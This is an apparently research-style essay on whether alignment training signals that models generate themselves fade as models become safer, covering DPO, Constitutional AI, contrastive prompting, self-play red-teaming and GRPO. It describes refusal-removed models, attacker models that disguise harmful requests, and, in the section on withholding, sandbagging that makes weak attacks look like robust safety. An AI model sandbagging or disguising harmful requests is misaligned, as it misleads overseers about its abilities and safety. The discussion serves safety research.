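# Do self-generated alignment signals degrade as models become more aligned?

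## How a model supplies its own alignment training

Language models learn safe behaviour partly from examples of unsafe behaviour. These examples usually come in preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explains that for a harmful request, the chosen answer can be a refusal and the rejected answer can contain the harmful content. Having people write and rank these answers is slow and expensive, so developers often have the model under training write them. But a well-behaved model asked for a rejected answer explaining how to break into a neighbour's wifi may reply "I can't help with that". Both answers in the pair are then refusals, and training on them teaches the model almost nothing about what to avoid.

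Some developers have found that safety training can be an obstacle when they need a model to produce harmful text for safety work. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) needed unsafe answers to train a classifier that flags harmful text. Because safety-aligned models "rarely generate unsafe output", they used a model without that training. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) needed a model to write prompts that trick another model into unsafe answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused, so they switched to a copy that someone had altered to stop it from refusing.

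A self-generated alignment signal is training data or reward for alignment that comes from the model itself rather than from people. Whether it degrades as models become more aligned depends on where each training method needs bad behavior and what stops a model from producing it.

### The kinds of model

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text over an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets and has not yet been trained to be an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and after that usually on preferences. In the standard pipeline, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, the model writes two answers, people pick the better one, a separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model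 towards answers with a high predicted score.

Training on examples and preferences that concern only how useful the answers are produces a helpful-only model, which follows harmful instructions about as readily as harmless ones. Safety training adds examples or preferences about harm and produces an aligned model, in the narrow sense that most of this literature uses. A refusal-removed model, also called "abliterated" or "uncensored", is an aligned model that was later altered to stop refusing.

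Removing a model's refusals can greatly change how it responds to harmful requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B and a version with refusal removed. On StrongREJECT, a set of openly harmful requests, the aligned version refused 97% and the altered version 12%. On the plain requests in another test set, HarmBench, the aligned version gave harmful answers 16% of the time and the altered version 75%. The altered version was also somewhat worse at following ordinary instructions, so the alteration affected more than refusal.

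These kinds overlap. *MLLMEraser* (2025) shows a base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, refusing a request for a fake product review without any dedicated safety training, and treats later alignment as strengthening this existing tendency. A developer who uses a base model to generate examples of bad behavior will therefore also get some refusals.

### What a model learns from a pair

Many of the methods below train with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to avoid the separate reward model. Training lowers a quantity called the loss. Its building block is the implicit reward, which measures how far the model has moved towards an answer $y$ since training began:

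$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The loss compares the implicit rewards of the two answers in each pair:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. $D$ is the collection of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model being trained, which has weights $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model before DPO. $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of the chosen answer rises relative to that of the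 rejected one, compared with the same ratio under the reference copy.

The gradient gives the change in the weights that each pair calls for:

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in the weights that most quickly raises the quantity after it. Training steps against the gradient, so each step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The $\sigma$ factor is a weight between 0 and 1, largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. At the start both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is one half. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, once the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 10 and that of the rejected one has fallen by 10, the weight is down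 to about 0.12 and the pair has mostly done its work.

If the same refusal is both the chosen and the rejected answer, the implicit rewards are equal, so the weight stays at one half however long training runs. But the difference in the final bracket is zero, so the pair does not change the model. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend this result to answers that are similar but not identical. They assume that an answer's log-probability changes smoothly with the model's internal representation of it, and prove that the size of the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' representations. They also report that the chosen and rejected answers become more alike as a model trains on its own pairs.

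Two refusals in different words still produce a nonzero gradient, but the model learns phrasing from it because the answers differ only in phrasing.

### Self-critique

Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, is the best-known method in which a model corrects its own answers. Ordinary preference training uses tens of thousands of human labels about harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to replace those labels with a short list of written principles, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. They started with a helpful-only model and first had it produce a bad answer for it to correct.

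The procedure starts with a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful-only model recommends a fictitious app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next, they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the hacking. Since a prompt with a revised answer has the same form as a prompt with a draft, the cycle can be repeated. The researchers ran it four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, over 182,831 prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, along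 with ordinary helpful answers.

The model critiques and revises its harmful draft, which never becomes a training example at this stage. If the draft already refuses, the model has little to criticize or change. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. Bai and colleagues say they started with a helpful-only model because they wanted to turn a purely helpful assistant into a harmless one. That choice does not by itself prove that an aligned model would have failed at the task.

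A second stage produces preferences. The newly fine-tuned model answers each harmful prompt twice. A feedback model, typically a plain pretrained one, is given both answers and one principle as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it assigns to options A and B become the label. The researchers combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a preference model on the combined data, and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. No step in this stage asks for a bad answer, so the contrast (the difference in quality or safety between the better and the worse answer) comes only from random variation between two samples from a model that has already learned from the revisions.

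Some preference pairs may teach a model very little about harm. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B, using DPO for the second stage and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. One prompt asked which bank robbers had been the most effective, and after the first stage both sampled answers were safe. One declined because the question would take an immense amount of research, and the other explained that bank robbery is a serious crime with severe consequences. GPT-4o chose the answer about research. In 3% of cases it could not choose at all, and Zhang dropped those pairs. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that get an unsafe answer, still fell from 71% to 42% over the two stages. Those figures don't separate the effects of the stages, so the improvement may owe more to the revisions in the first than to the preference pairs in the second.

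In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model on answers it had written and graded itself. They first fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each. It graded each answer three times from 0 to 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the scores were averaged. The answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a preference pair, with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced the next model, which generated 6,942 pairs to train the model after it.

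The rejected answer in this loop is the worst of four honest attempts, and the work concerned general instruction-following more than safety, so no step requires the model to misbehave. The procedure discards the pair when the best and worst answers get the same score, so a model that graded all its answers alike would produce no training data. *More is Less* (2025) lists other arrangements that give part of the work to another model. In one, a separate reward model does the grading. In others, GPT-4o or a larger model writes the chosen answer, and the model under training supplies only the rejected one.

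### Contrasting prompts

A developer can prompt a model for two answers that differ, rather than rely on chance to make them differ. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) shows why this might be useful. In one of its conversations, a user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone. Two answers sampled from the same prompt both went along with it, so the scoring model's preference for one of them, by 0.58 to 0.42, was mostly noise.

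Yang and colleagues write every prompt in two versions. Just before the assistant's turn, a short description in brackets asks for a harmless answer in one version and a harmful answer in the other. The model answers both. The answer to the good prompt is labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. No judge is needed because the prompt determines the label. In the example of the damaging claim, the model responded to the good prompt by warning that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, and to the bad prompt with cheerful encouragement. The researchers aim to keep the two prompts otherwise as similar as possible, so that training on the pairs does not also teach irrelevant differences in style. They then train a preference model on the pairs and use it for reinforcement learning. They generated the answers with base models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, and human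 raters found the results less harmful than those of same-prompt sampling.

Of the approaches covered here, contrastive prompting most directly requires the model to behave badly, since half of its responses are supposed to be bad. Refusals also corrupt the training data most directly in this approach, because each response is labeled according to its prompt. If the model refuses a prompt that asks for bad behavior, the refusal is labeled as the response to avoid.

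Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, add a check that would catch many such cases. Their good prompt describes an AI bound by strict ethical guidelines, their bad prompt an AI that can generate anything regardless of ethics. Once the model has written both answers, it scores the pair by

$$R=\log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_1\mid p_-,q)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_2\mid p_-,q)}$$

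where $q$ is the user's question, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the good and bad prompts, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the answers they produced, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Each logarithm measures how much more natural an answer is under the good prompt than under the bad one. The score then enters the DPO loss, within fixed limits, as the margin by which the chosen answer should win. If the model refuses in much the same words under both prompts, $R$ comes out near zero and the pair asks for almost no margin.

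Liu, Bai and colleagues argue that already aligned models can still use the method, because the second answer only has to be less safe than the first, not dangerous. This is logically correct, but it leaves open how much less safe an aligned model's second answer will be. Their main experiments don't settle this, because they used Llama 2 models tuned only to follow instructions. *QA-LIGN* (2025) avoids the issue in its DPO baseline by using an aligned Llama to write the chosen answers and an uncensored variant of the same model to write the rejected ones.

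### Self-play

In self-play, a model or copies of it take opposing roles and learn from the outcome. Liu, Jiang and colleagues have one model act as attacker and defender in turn. A round starts with a seed request, either harmful (write a program that deletes government files) or harmless but similar in form (write a program that reads public files). As attacker, the model reasons privately and rewrites the seed to disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious. As defender, the same model sees only the rewritten request and answers it.

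An outside classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the request in the round was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender gains reward for a harmless answer and loses it for a harmful one, and the attacker receives the opposite. The defender also gains by refusing harmful requests and by answering harmless ones, so the attacker can win by provoking a needless refusal. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmless, which stops the defender from winning by refusing everything.

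This method works only if the attacker writes requests with real harmful intent and some of them succeed. Some must succeed because the algorithm subtracts the average reward for each role and divides by the spread, so the model learns from rounds that went better or worse than usual. If every attack fails in the same way, every round gets the same safety reward, which then carries no information, just as a preference pair with two identical responses carries none.

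Paulus and colleagues keep the attacker and the defender as separate models and have a judge compare two answers at a time instead of scoring one. They argue against using one set of weights for both roles because a model that can generate harmful attacks under the right prompt will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. If they are right, self-play within one model undermines itself, because every gain in the defender's safety reduces the attacks the model can generate. "Necessarily" seems too strong, though. Writing a deceptive request in a training role differs from answering one for a user, and a model could learn to do the first without the second. Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained the aligned Llama in both roles, and attacks on it became less successful. Paulus and colleagues also did not need to replace every model in their experiments, since they used the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B as an attacker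 without removing its refusals.

### Refusing, withholding and lacking the ability

"More aligned" can describe models that fail to supply bad conduct for quite different reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

Refusal is comparatively easy to detect. A classifier such as WildGuard can count refusals, and the developer knows which examples are missing. There is good evidence that refusal was the main obstacle for Llama 3.1 8B, since the altered copy readily produced harmful answers and served as an attacker. Developers can also use a less aligned model from the outset. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes safety training in which a model must recover from an unsafe line of reasoning, and takes that reasoning from DSQwen-7B because that model's safety alignment is weak.

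A model that deliberately withheld effort would still appear to cooperate. It would accept the task and return something of the right form but weaker than it could have managed, such as a "harmful" answer with the dangerous part wrong, or a critique that omits the worst fault in a draft. Researchers call this sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability without disclosing it. Sandbagging would appear as a small contrast in the training data and as a low attack success rate in self-play. A good defender also produces a low attack success rate, so a developer could easily mistake weak attacks for robust safety. Detecting sandbagging requires independent evidence of what the model can do, for instance from fine-tuning it on strong examples and checking whether its output suddenly improves. Constitutional AI, contrastive prompting and self-play include no such check.

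A model that lacks the ability tries and fails, and it keeps failing when the prompt or incentive changes. Zhang's Llama 3 8B is a partial example. Many of its revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, and after training on them the model began repeating polite closing lines. Bai and colleagues had a milder problem, in which their model wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, and they addressed it by adding worked examples to the prompt. Both failures came from limited skill, not from too much alignment. Whether alignment training can itself erode a model's skill at imitating bad conduct is a separate question, and in a single transcript such a loss would look the same as sandbagging. Removing refusals would not restore a lost skill, and there is no reason to assume that it would stop a model from sandbagging.

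## The case that the signal fades

A model can stop supplying a useful training signal because it misbehaves less often, even if it never refuses, holds back or loses any ability. The methods in the previous section learn mostly from differences between answers, and alignment training makes the worse kind of answer rare. Each successful round therefore leaves the next with fewer differences to learn from. On this view, a developer can delay the loss by sampling more or choosing better prompts, but cannot avoid it while the model being trained is the only source of examples.

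How the signal fades depends on the grading. If a grader only labels answers safe or unsafe, prompts that produce both kinds become scarce. If the grader gives scores, there is nearly always a best and a worst answer, but the gap between them can shrink until the model learns little from comparing them.

### How many prompts yield a pair

Suppose a model answers a prompt unsafely with probability $p$, and a developer samples $K$ independent answers. All of them are unsafe with probability $p^K$ and all of them are safe with probability $(1-p)^K$. The prompt yields both kinds of answer with the probability that remains:

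$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this formula as a theorem about safety training and point out that it goes to zero when a model is almost always safe or almost always unsafe. The table below uses $K=8$ and counts one preference pair for each usable prompt.

| Unsafe rate $p$ | Prompts that yield both kinds | Prompts for 10,000 pairs | Answers to generate |
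|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 12,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 129,000 | 1.0 million |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.25 million | 10 million |

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed, but not the total number of answers the model has to write. For small $p$, the share of usable prompts is close to $Kp$, so doubling $K$ nearly doubles that share but also doubles the number of answers per prompt. At $p=0.001$, going from 8 answers to 64 raises the share to 6.2% and cuts the prompts needed to about 161,000, but the model still has to write about 10 million answers. A usable pair takes roughly $1/p$ answers whatever the value of $K$. If each halving of the unsafe rate takes about the same number of pairs, each halving requires twice as much sampling as the one before.

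A large developer could generate ten million answers, but grading them may be harder. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe answer but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. At $p=0.2$, about 4% of the answers it flags are safe. At $p=0.001$, it raises about ten false alarms for every real failure, so most of the answers labeled "unsafe" in the training data are safe.

The formula also assumes that every prompt carries the same risk, which is probably far from true. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful prompts, half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 92% of all answers would have to be unsafe to produce that many such groups. Before training, the four models they studied gave unsafe answers to 35% to 57% of HarmBench prompts. Some training prompts therefore probably got unsafe answers nearly every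 time and others almost never.

For a given average unsafe rate, fewer prompts yield both safe and unsafe answers when the risk is uneven. A model that fails 20% of the time on one prompt in twenty, and never on the rest, has an average unsafe rate of 1%, but only 4.2% of its prompts yield both kinds of answer, compared with 7.7% under uniform risk. Training only on the risky prompts raises the yield to 83%. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, filtered coding problems this way, sampling 16 solutions per problem and keeping the problems that a reference model solved between 1 and 14 times. But the supply of such prompts shrinks as the model improves, and then a person, or an attacker model trained for the purpose, has to find new ones.

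### Why identical rewards teach nothing

Much current reinforcement learning on language models uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes an advantage that determines how strongly training pushes towards or away from that answer:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. In a group with seven safe answers and one unsafe answer, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The unsafe answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 and each safe answer gets about +0.4, so a rare failure produces a strong correction. If all eight answers are safe, or all eight are unsafe, every reward equals the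 average, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient.

The problem predates GRPO and affects other reinforcement learning algorithms. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever its rewards vary little, and extends the result to PPO, an older algorithm. Optimizers that rescale each update don't fix this, because they rescale the whole batch together and prompts with little reward variation still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

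Training can still change the model when all the rewards in a group are equal, because developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the penalty's effect using 190 math problems that a small model either always solved or never solved in 512 attempts. Training on those problems produced no advantage signal, and the penalty dominated the updates. In safety training, the reference is often the model from before that training, so a group of all-safe responses could pull the model slightly back towards its earlier behavior.

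Groups like these are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that the share of training steps with identical rewards rose from 53.6% early to 61.8% late in a run on math problems with groups of eight. That share combines all-correct groups with all-wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much of the lost signal came from success.

Aphale and Liu's coding experiments show what can happen when too few groups contain both right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then ran GRPO with groups of eight. At that size, more than half the groups carry no signal once the success rate drops below 8.3%. The model with the longest fine-tuning started out best, solving 18.7% of problems per attempt against 15.1% for the shortest, but its success rate fell to 2% by step 200 of GRPO. At its peak it solved 48% of problems within ten tries,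 compared with 81% for the model with the shortest fine-tuning. Aphale and Liu attribute the collapse to fine-tuning having narrowed the range of answers the model would try. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started at 35% to 41%, stayed well above the threshold and did not collapse. The same arithmetic applies to safety, except that the answers that become rare as a model grows more aligned are the bad ones.

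There is also evidence that safety training makes bad behavior rarer in a model's samples. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes an environment in which reinforcement learning rewarded harmful conduct. Two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit it, while safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. This kind of reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior a model already produces, and the chat models rarely produced the harmful behavior. The rarity that leaves alignment training with few bad examples therefore also makes a model less likely to learn harmful behavior when it is rewarded.

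### When both answers improve together

In the self-rewarding loop described earlier, a model writes several answers, grades them and trains on the best and worst. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score these pairs over four rounds of training Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the two scores shrank about ninefold as the worst answers' scores rose toward those of the best.

In symbols, their bound from the previous section, with $h_w$ and $h_l$ as the internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, is

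$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\|\le C\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

$C$ is the maximum rate at which the log-probability's gradient changes along the straight line from one representation to the other. It is finite under the proof's assumption that this rate varies continuously, because a continuous function on a closed segment has a maximum. As the two answers grow more alike, their representations converge, so the DPO update must shrink.

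The proof makes the idealized assumptions that answers and representations match one-to-one and that this match stays fixed while the weights change, although training changes the representations too. The theorem also doesn't give a value for $C$. If $C$ is large, two very similar answers can still produce a sizable update. So the bound makes fading plausible, but it doesn't show that a ninefold smaller score gap means a ninefold smaller gradient.

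Wang and colleagues' remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, uses the initial model's answers to provide some of the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. For each prompt, the current model and the initial model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all fourteen. The chosen answer is the current model's best, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of the fourteen. The method drops pairs in which the chosen answer doesn't score higher than the rejected one.

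A further step improves the chosen answers. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which generates seven more answers. The best of these replaces the current chosen answer if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the improved pairs. Because each round includes two training runs, the researchers ran the full method for two rounds and plain self-rewarding for four.

They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. Llama 3.1 8B won 5.96% of comparisons before any of this training.

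| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
| With past rejected answers only | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| Full method | 19.07 | 29.44 | – | – |

Past answers account for nearly all of the final gain. The timing also fits the theory. In round 1 the current model is the initial model, so there are no older answers and the advantage is under one point. It grows to 4 points in round 2 and 10 in round 3, once the model has changed from its initial version. The future model reaches about the same score in fewer rounds but adds only 0.38 points to the best result.

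A second experiment suggests a rival explanation, that the trouble may lie partly in bad labels, which a better judge can fix without any older answers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judging with AutoJ-13B, a separate model trained to grade answers, plain self-rewarding reached a win rate of 28.94%, almost exactly what past rejections had achieved. However, much of this gain may come from longer answers. On the version of the win rate that AlpacaEval corrects for its judge's bias toward long answers, plain self-rewarding with AutoJ-13B scored 19.59% in the same round, slightly below the 19.92% it got when judging itself, while past rejections reached 25.73%. Combining AutoJ-13B with the full method gave the highest raw win rate, 35.40%, but only 19.87% after the correction.

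The benefit also varied between models. The full method nearly doubled the win rate of Qwen2.5 7B, from 18.14% to 35.90%, and raised that of Mistral 7B from 27.58% to 35.16%. Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 32.91% to 33.66%, or from 35.57% to 38.70% after the length correction. The effect was weakest on the largest model tested, so the finding may not extend to frontier models, but one large model isn't enough to show whether scale matters.

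### Learning with a smaller gap

The main difficulty for the fading view is that plain self-rewarding kept improving while its gap shrank ninefold (first row of the table). The gains were about 5.0, 4.7, 1.4 and 2.6 points, so they slowed but did not stop. Two other benchmarks showed small declines. The score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, peaked at 9.4 in round 3 and fell to 8.8 in round 4, and the score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench slipped from 5.74 to 5.66. A rising win rate can also hide losses. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which self-training damages other abilities while the target score goes up. Still, four rounds were not enough to produce the collapse that the theorem seems to predict.

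All of this evidence concerns helpfulness, so it can't show whether the signal fades faster in safety training. An answer about gardening can nearly always be clearer or more complete, so a grader will find differences among seven attempts. A refusal to help build a bomb leaves less room for improvement, so those differences might disappear sooner.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, ran the self-rewarding loop on safety prompts, with GPT-5 scoring the results. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and Qwen2.5 7B rose from 86.6% to 88.8%, then 89.8%, then 90.1%. Qwen's gains shrank each round, as the fading view predicts, even though its score was still about 10 points below the maximum. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4%.

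Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse to inaccurate grading by the model, not to the size of the gap. They measured how often each model's verdicts on its own answers agreed with GPT-5's. For Llama 3.2 3B, agreement fell from 71.8% to 44.4% during training. To test whether bad grading causes the damage, they took Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement started at 84.8%, and flipped some of its correct labels. At about 80.6% agreement, three rounds of training raised the model's score by only 0.3 points. At 72.1%, the score fell by 13.3 points, and at 17% it ended at 11.6%.

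They also did the reverse, correcting some of the model's wrong labels, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 95.6% instead of 92.2%. This is a problem for a simple version of the fading view, because better labels alone more than doubled the improvement under the same training recipe. The model's own answers still had enough contrast for it to learn from.

In a further control, the researchers trained one model with a fixed judge and another that kept judging itself as it changed. Both started at 72.1% agreement and took the same first step. After that, the self-judging model lost another 12.8 points, while the model with the fixed judge lost 0.1. Training on bad labels had made the self-judging model a worse grader, which made its next labels worse.

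The two explanations may be connected, because similar answers are harder to grade. *AIPO* (2024) found that chosen and rejected answers from the model being trained were much more alike than answers from other sources, and that reward models struggled to rank them. It also suggests that forcing a model to separate near-identical answers can make the gradient too large, which leads to longer, less informative answers. *S-SPPO* (2026) likewise traces the breakdown of a self-play method to judges that confidently pick a winner between answers that mean practically the same thing. If that is right, training doesn't always weaken as the gap shrinks. The pairs can still change the model, but in ways that have little to do with quality. The false-alarm arithmetic above gives the same result for rare failures.

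### Fading as a sign of success

The most direct reply to the fading view is that it is not a flaw for the signal to fade once the model has nothing more to learn from the prompts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat groups in which every response is safe as saturation on prompts the model already handles. They are concerned about groups in which every response is unsafe.

There is a precise version of the reply. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN, which uses a human-written answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference. They prove that if the model's answers already have the same distribution as the human ones, leaving the model unchanged is optimal. The reasoning is short. Let $\hat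 r$ be the implicit reward from DPO, $y$ a human answer, $y'$ a model answer and $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$ the loss. Because $\ell$ is convex,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)\big]\;\ge\;\ell\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')]\big)=\ell(0)=\log 2$$

The middle step holds because $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so their implicit rewards are equal on average. An unchanged model has implicit rewards of zero, so its loss is exactly $\log 2$, the lowest possible in this case. Chen, Deng and colleagues also prove the converse. If the distributions differ, some other model achieves a loss below $\log 2$ for a suitable setting of the strength parameter, so training can still change the model.

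In this setting, the remaining signal measures the remaining distance between the model and its target. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that a version of SPIN with a linear loss is equivalent to minimizing the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The original experiments are consistent with this. SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and later gains approached zero.

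However, the guarantee depends on the human answers, which give the model a fixed target as it changes. The model stops improving once it matches them, and Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that fixed human data limits how good the model can get. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, four rounds of SPIN took Llama 3.1 8B only from 5.96% to 6.83% on AlpacaEval, while plain self-rewarding reached 19.69% because its chosen answers could improve too.

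Self-rewarding has no such fixed target, so when a model's best and worst answers become indistinguishable, this shows only that its answers match its own preferences. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated self-rewarding improves a model and that the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But the reward in the proof is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, so "improving" means giving more probability to the answers it already favors. At the end of this process, the model would give the same answer to a prompt every time, leaving no contrast between best and worst, whether or not that answer was good.

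Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that the signal can vanish while a model still gives many unsafe answers. In GRPO, a group of answers that are all unsafe produces a gradient of zero. Ordinary GRPO only reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench from 38.2% to 32.6%. Their method, which among other changes trains on a safe reference answer when the relative signal collapses, reduced the rate to 3.2%.

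Even a model that reaches SPIN's stopping point may not stay there. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the model's answer is identical to the human one, the loss is the same constant for every possible model, so it does not keep the model from drifting. The SPIN theorem requires only that the distributions match, in which case individual answers still differ and the loss still penalizes drift. But SPIN was unsteady in the paper's tests, where its average over ten benchmarks peaked at 41.14 in the third round and slipped to 40.62 by the fifth. *SPACE* (2025) also sets out to repair SPIN's unstable convergence.

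Wang, Sun and colleagues' fix resembles Temporal Self-Rewarding. They also train the model to prefer its current answer to one from the initial model, because those two answers still differ after the current answer has become indistinguishable from the human one. Their method also drops the reference model from the loss. Its score rose in every round and ended at 43.47, compared with 41.79 for the same method without the older answers. Two groups using different losses and benchmarks therefore got better results by reintroducing the model's early answers. Neither group studied safety, and old answers may become too easy to beat as the model improves.

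For safety, the reply that fading means success holds only to the extent that the prompts expose the model's remaining failures. The aligned Llama 3.1 8B had a 97% refusal rate on StrongREJECT but gave harmful answers 16% of the time on HarmBench. With groups of eight answers per prompt, at most 22% of the StrongREJECT prompts would yield both a refusal and something else, while up to 75% of the HarmBench prompts would yield both safe and harmful answers. A developer who trained only on StrongREJECT could run short of failures and conclude that the work was nearly done, even though the same model still failed on about one HarmBench request in six.

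## The case that competition renews the signal

An attacker that earns reward whenever the defender gives a bad answer can look for failures that a fixed set of prompts misses. Once the defender learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning reward, so training pushes the attacker towards harder ones. On this view, the attacker improves as the defender becomes safer, and the training data gets harder instead of running out.

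With an attacker, the number of answers that must be sampled depends on the model's unsafe rate on the attacker's prompts rather than on a fixed set. If that rate is 0.001 on ordinary prompts but 0.2 on the attacker's, collecting 10,000 preference pairs takes about a hundredth as many answers, not counting the compute needed to train the attacker.

But the attacker and defender have to stay fairly evenly matched. The attacker's reward is highest when every attack succeeds, while the defender learns most when about half succeed, because its rewards then vary most. If every attack fails, neither side has anything to learn from. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker alone first, because otherwise the defender tended to dominate.

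### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu, Jiang and colleagues give this view a theoretical basis. They treat their self-play method, Self-RedTeam, as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the defender gains the attacker loses. The idealized game is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's policies, and $V$ is the average score that a judge gives the defender's answers to the attacker's prompts. The attacker tries to make $V$ small and the defender tries to make it large. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, and scores 0.

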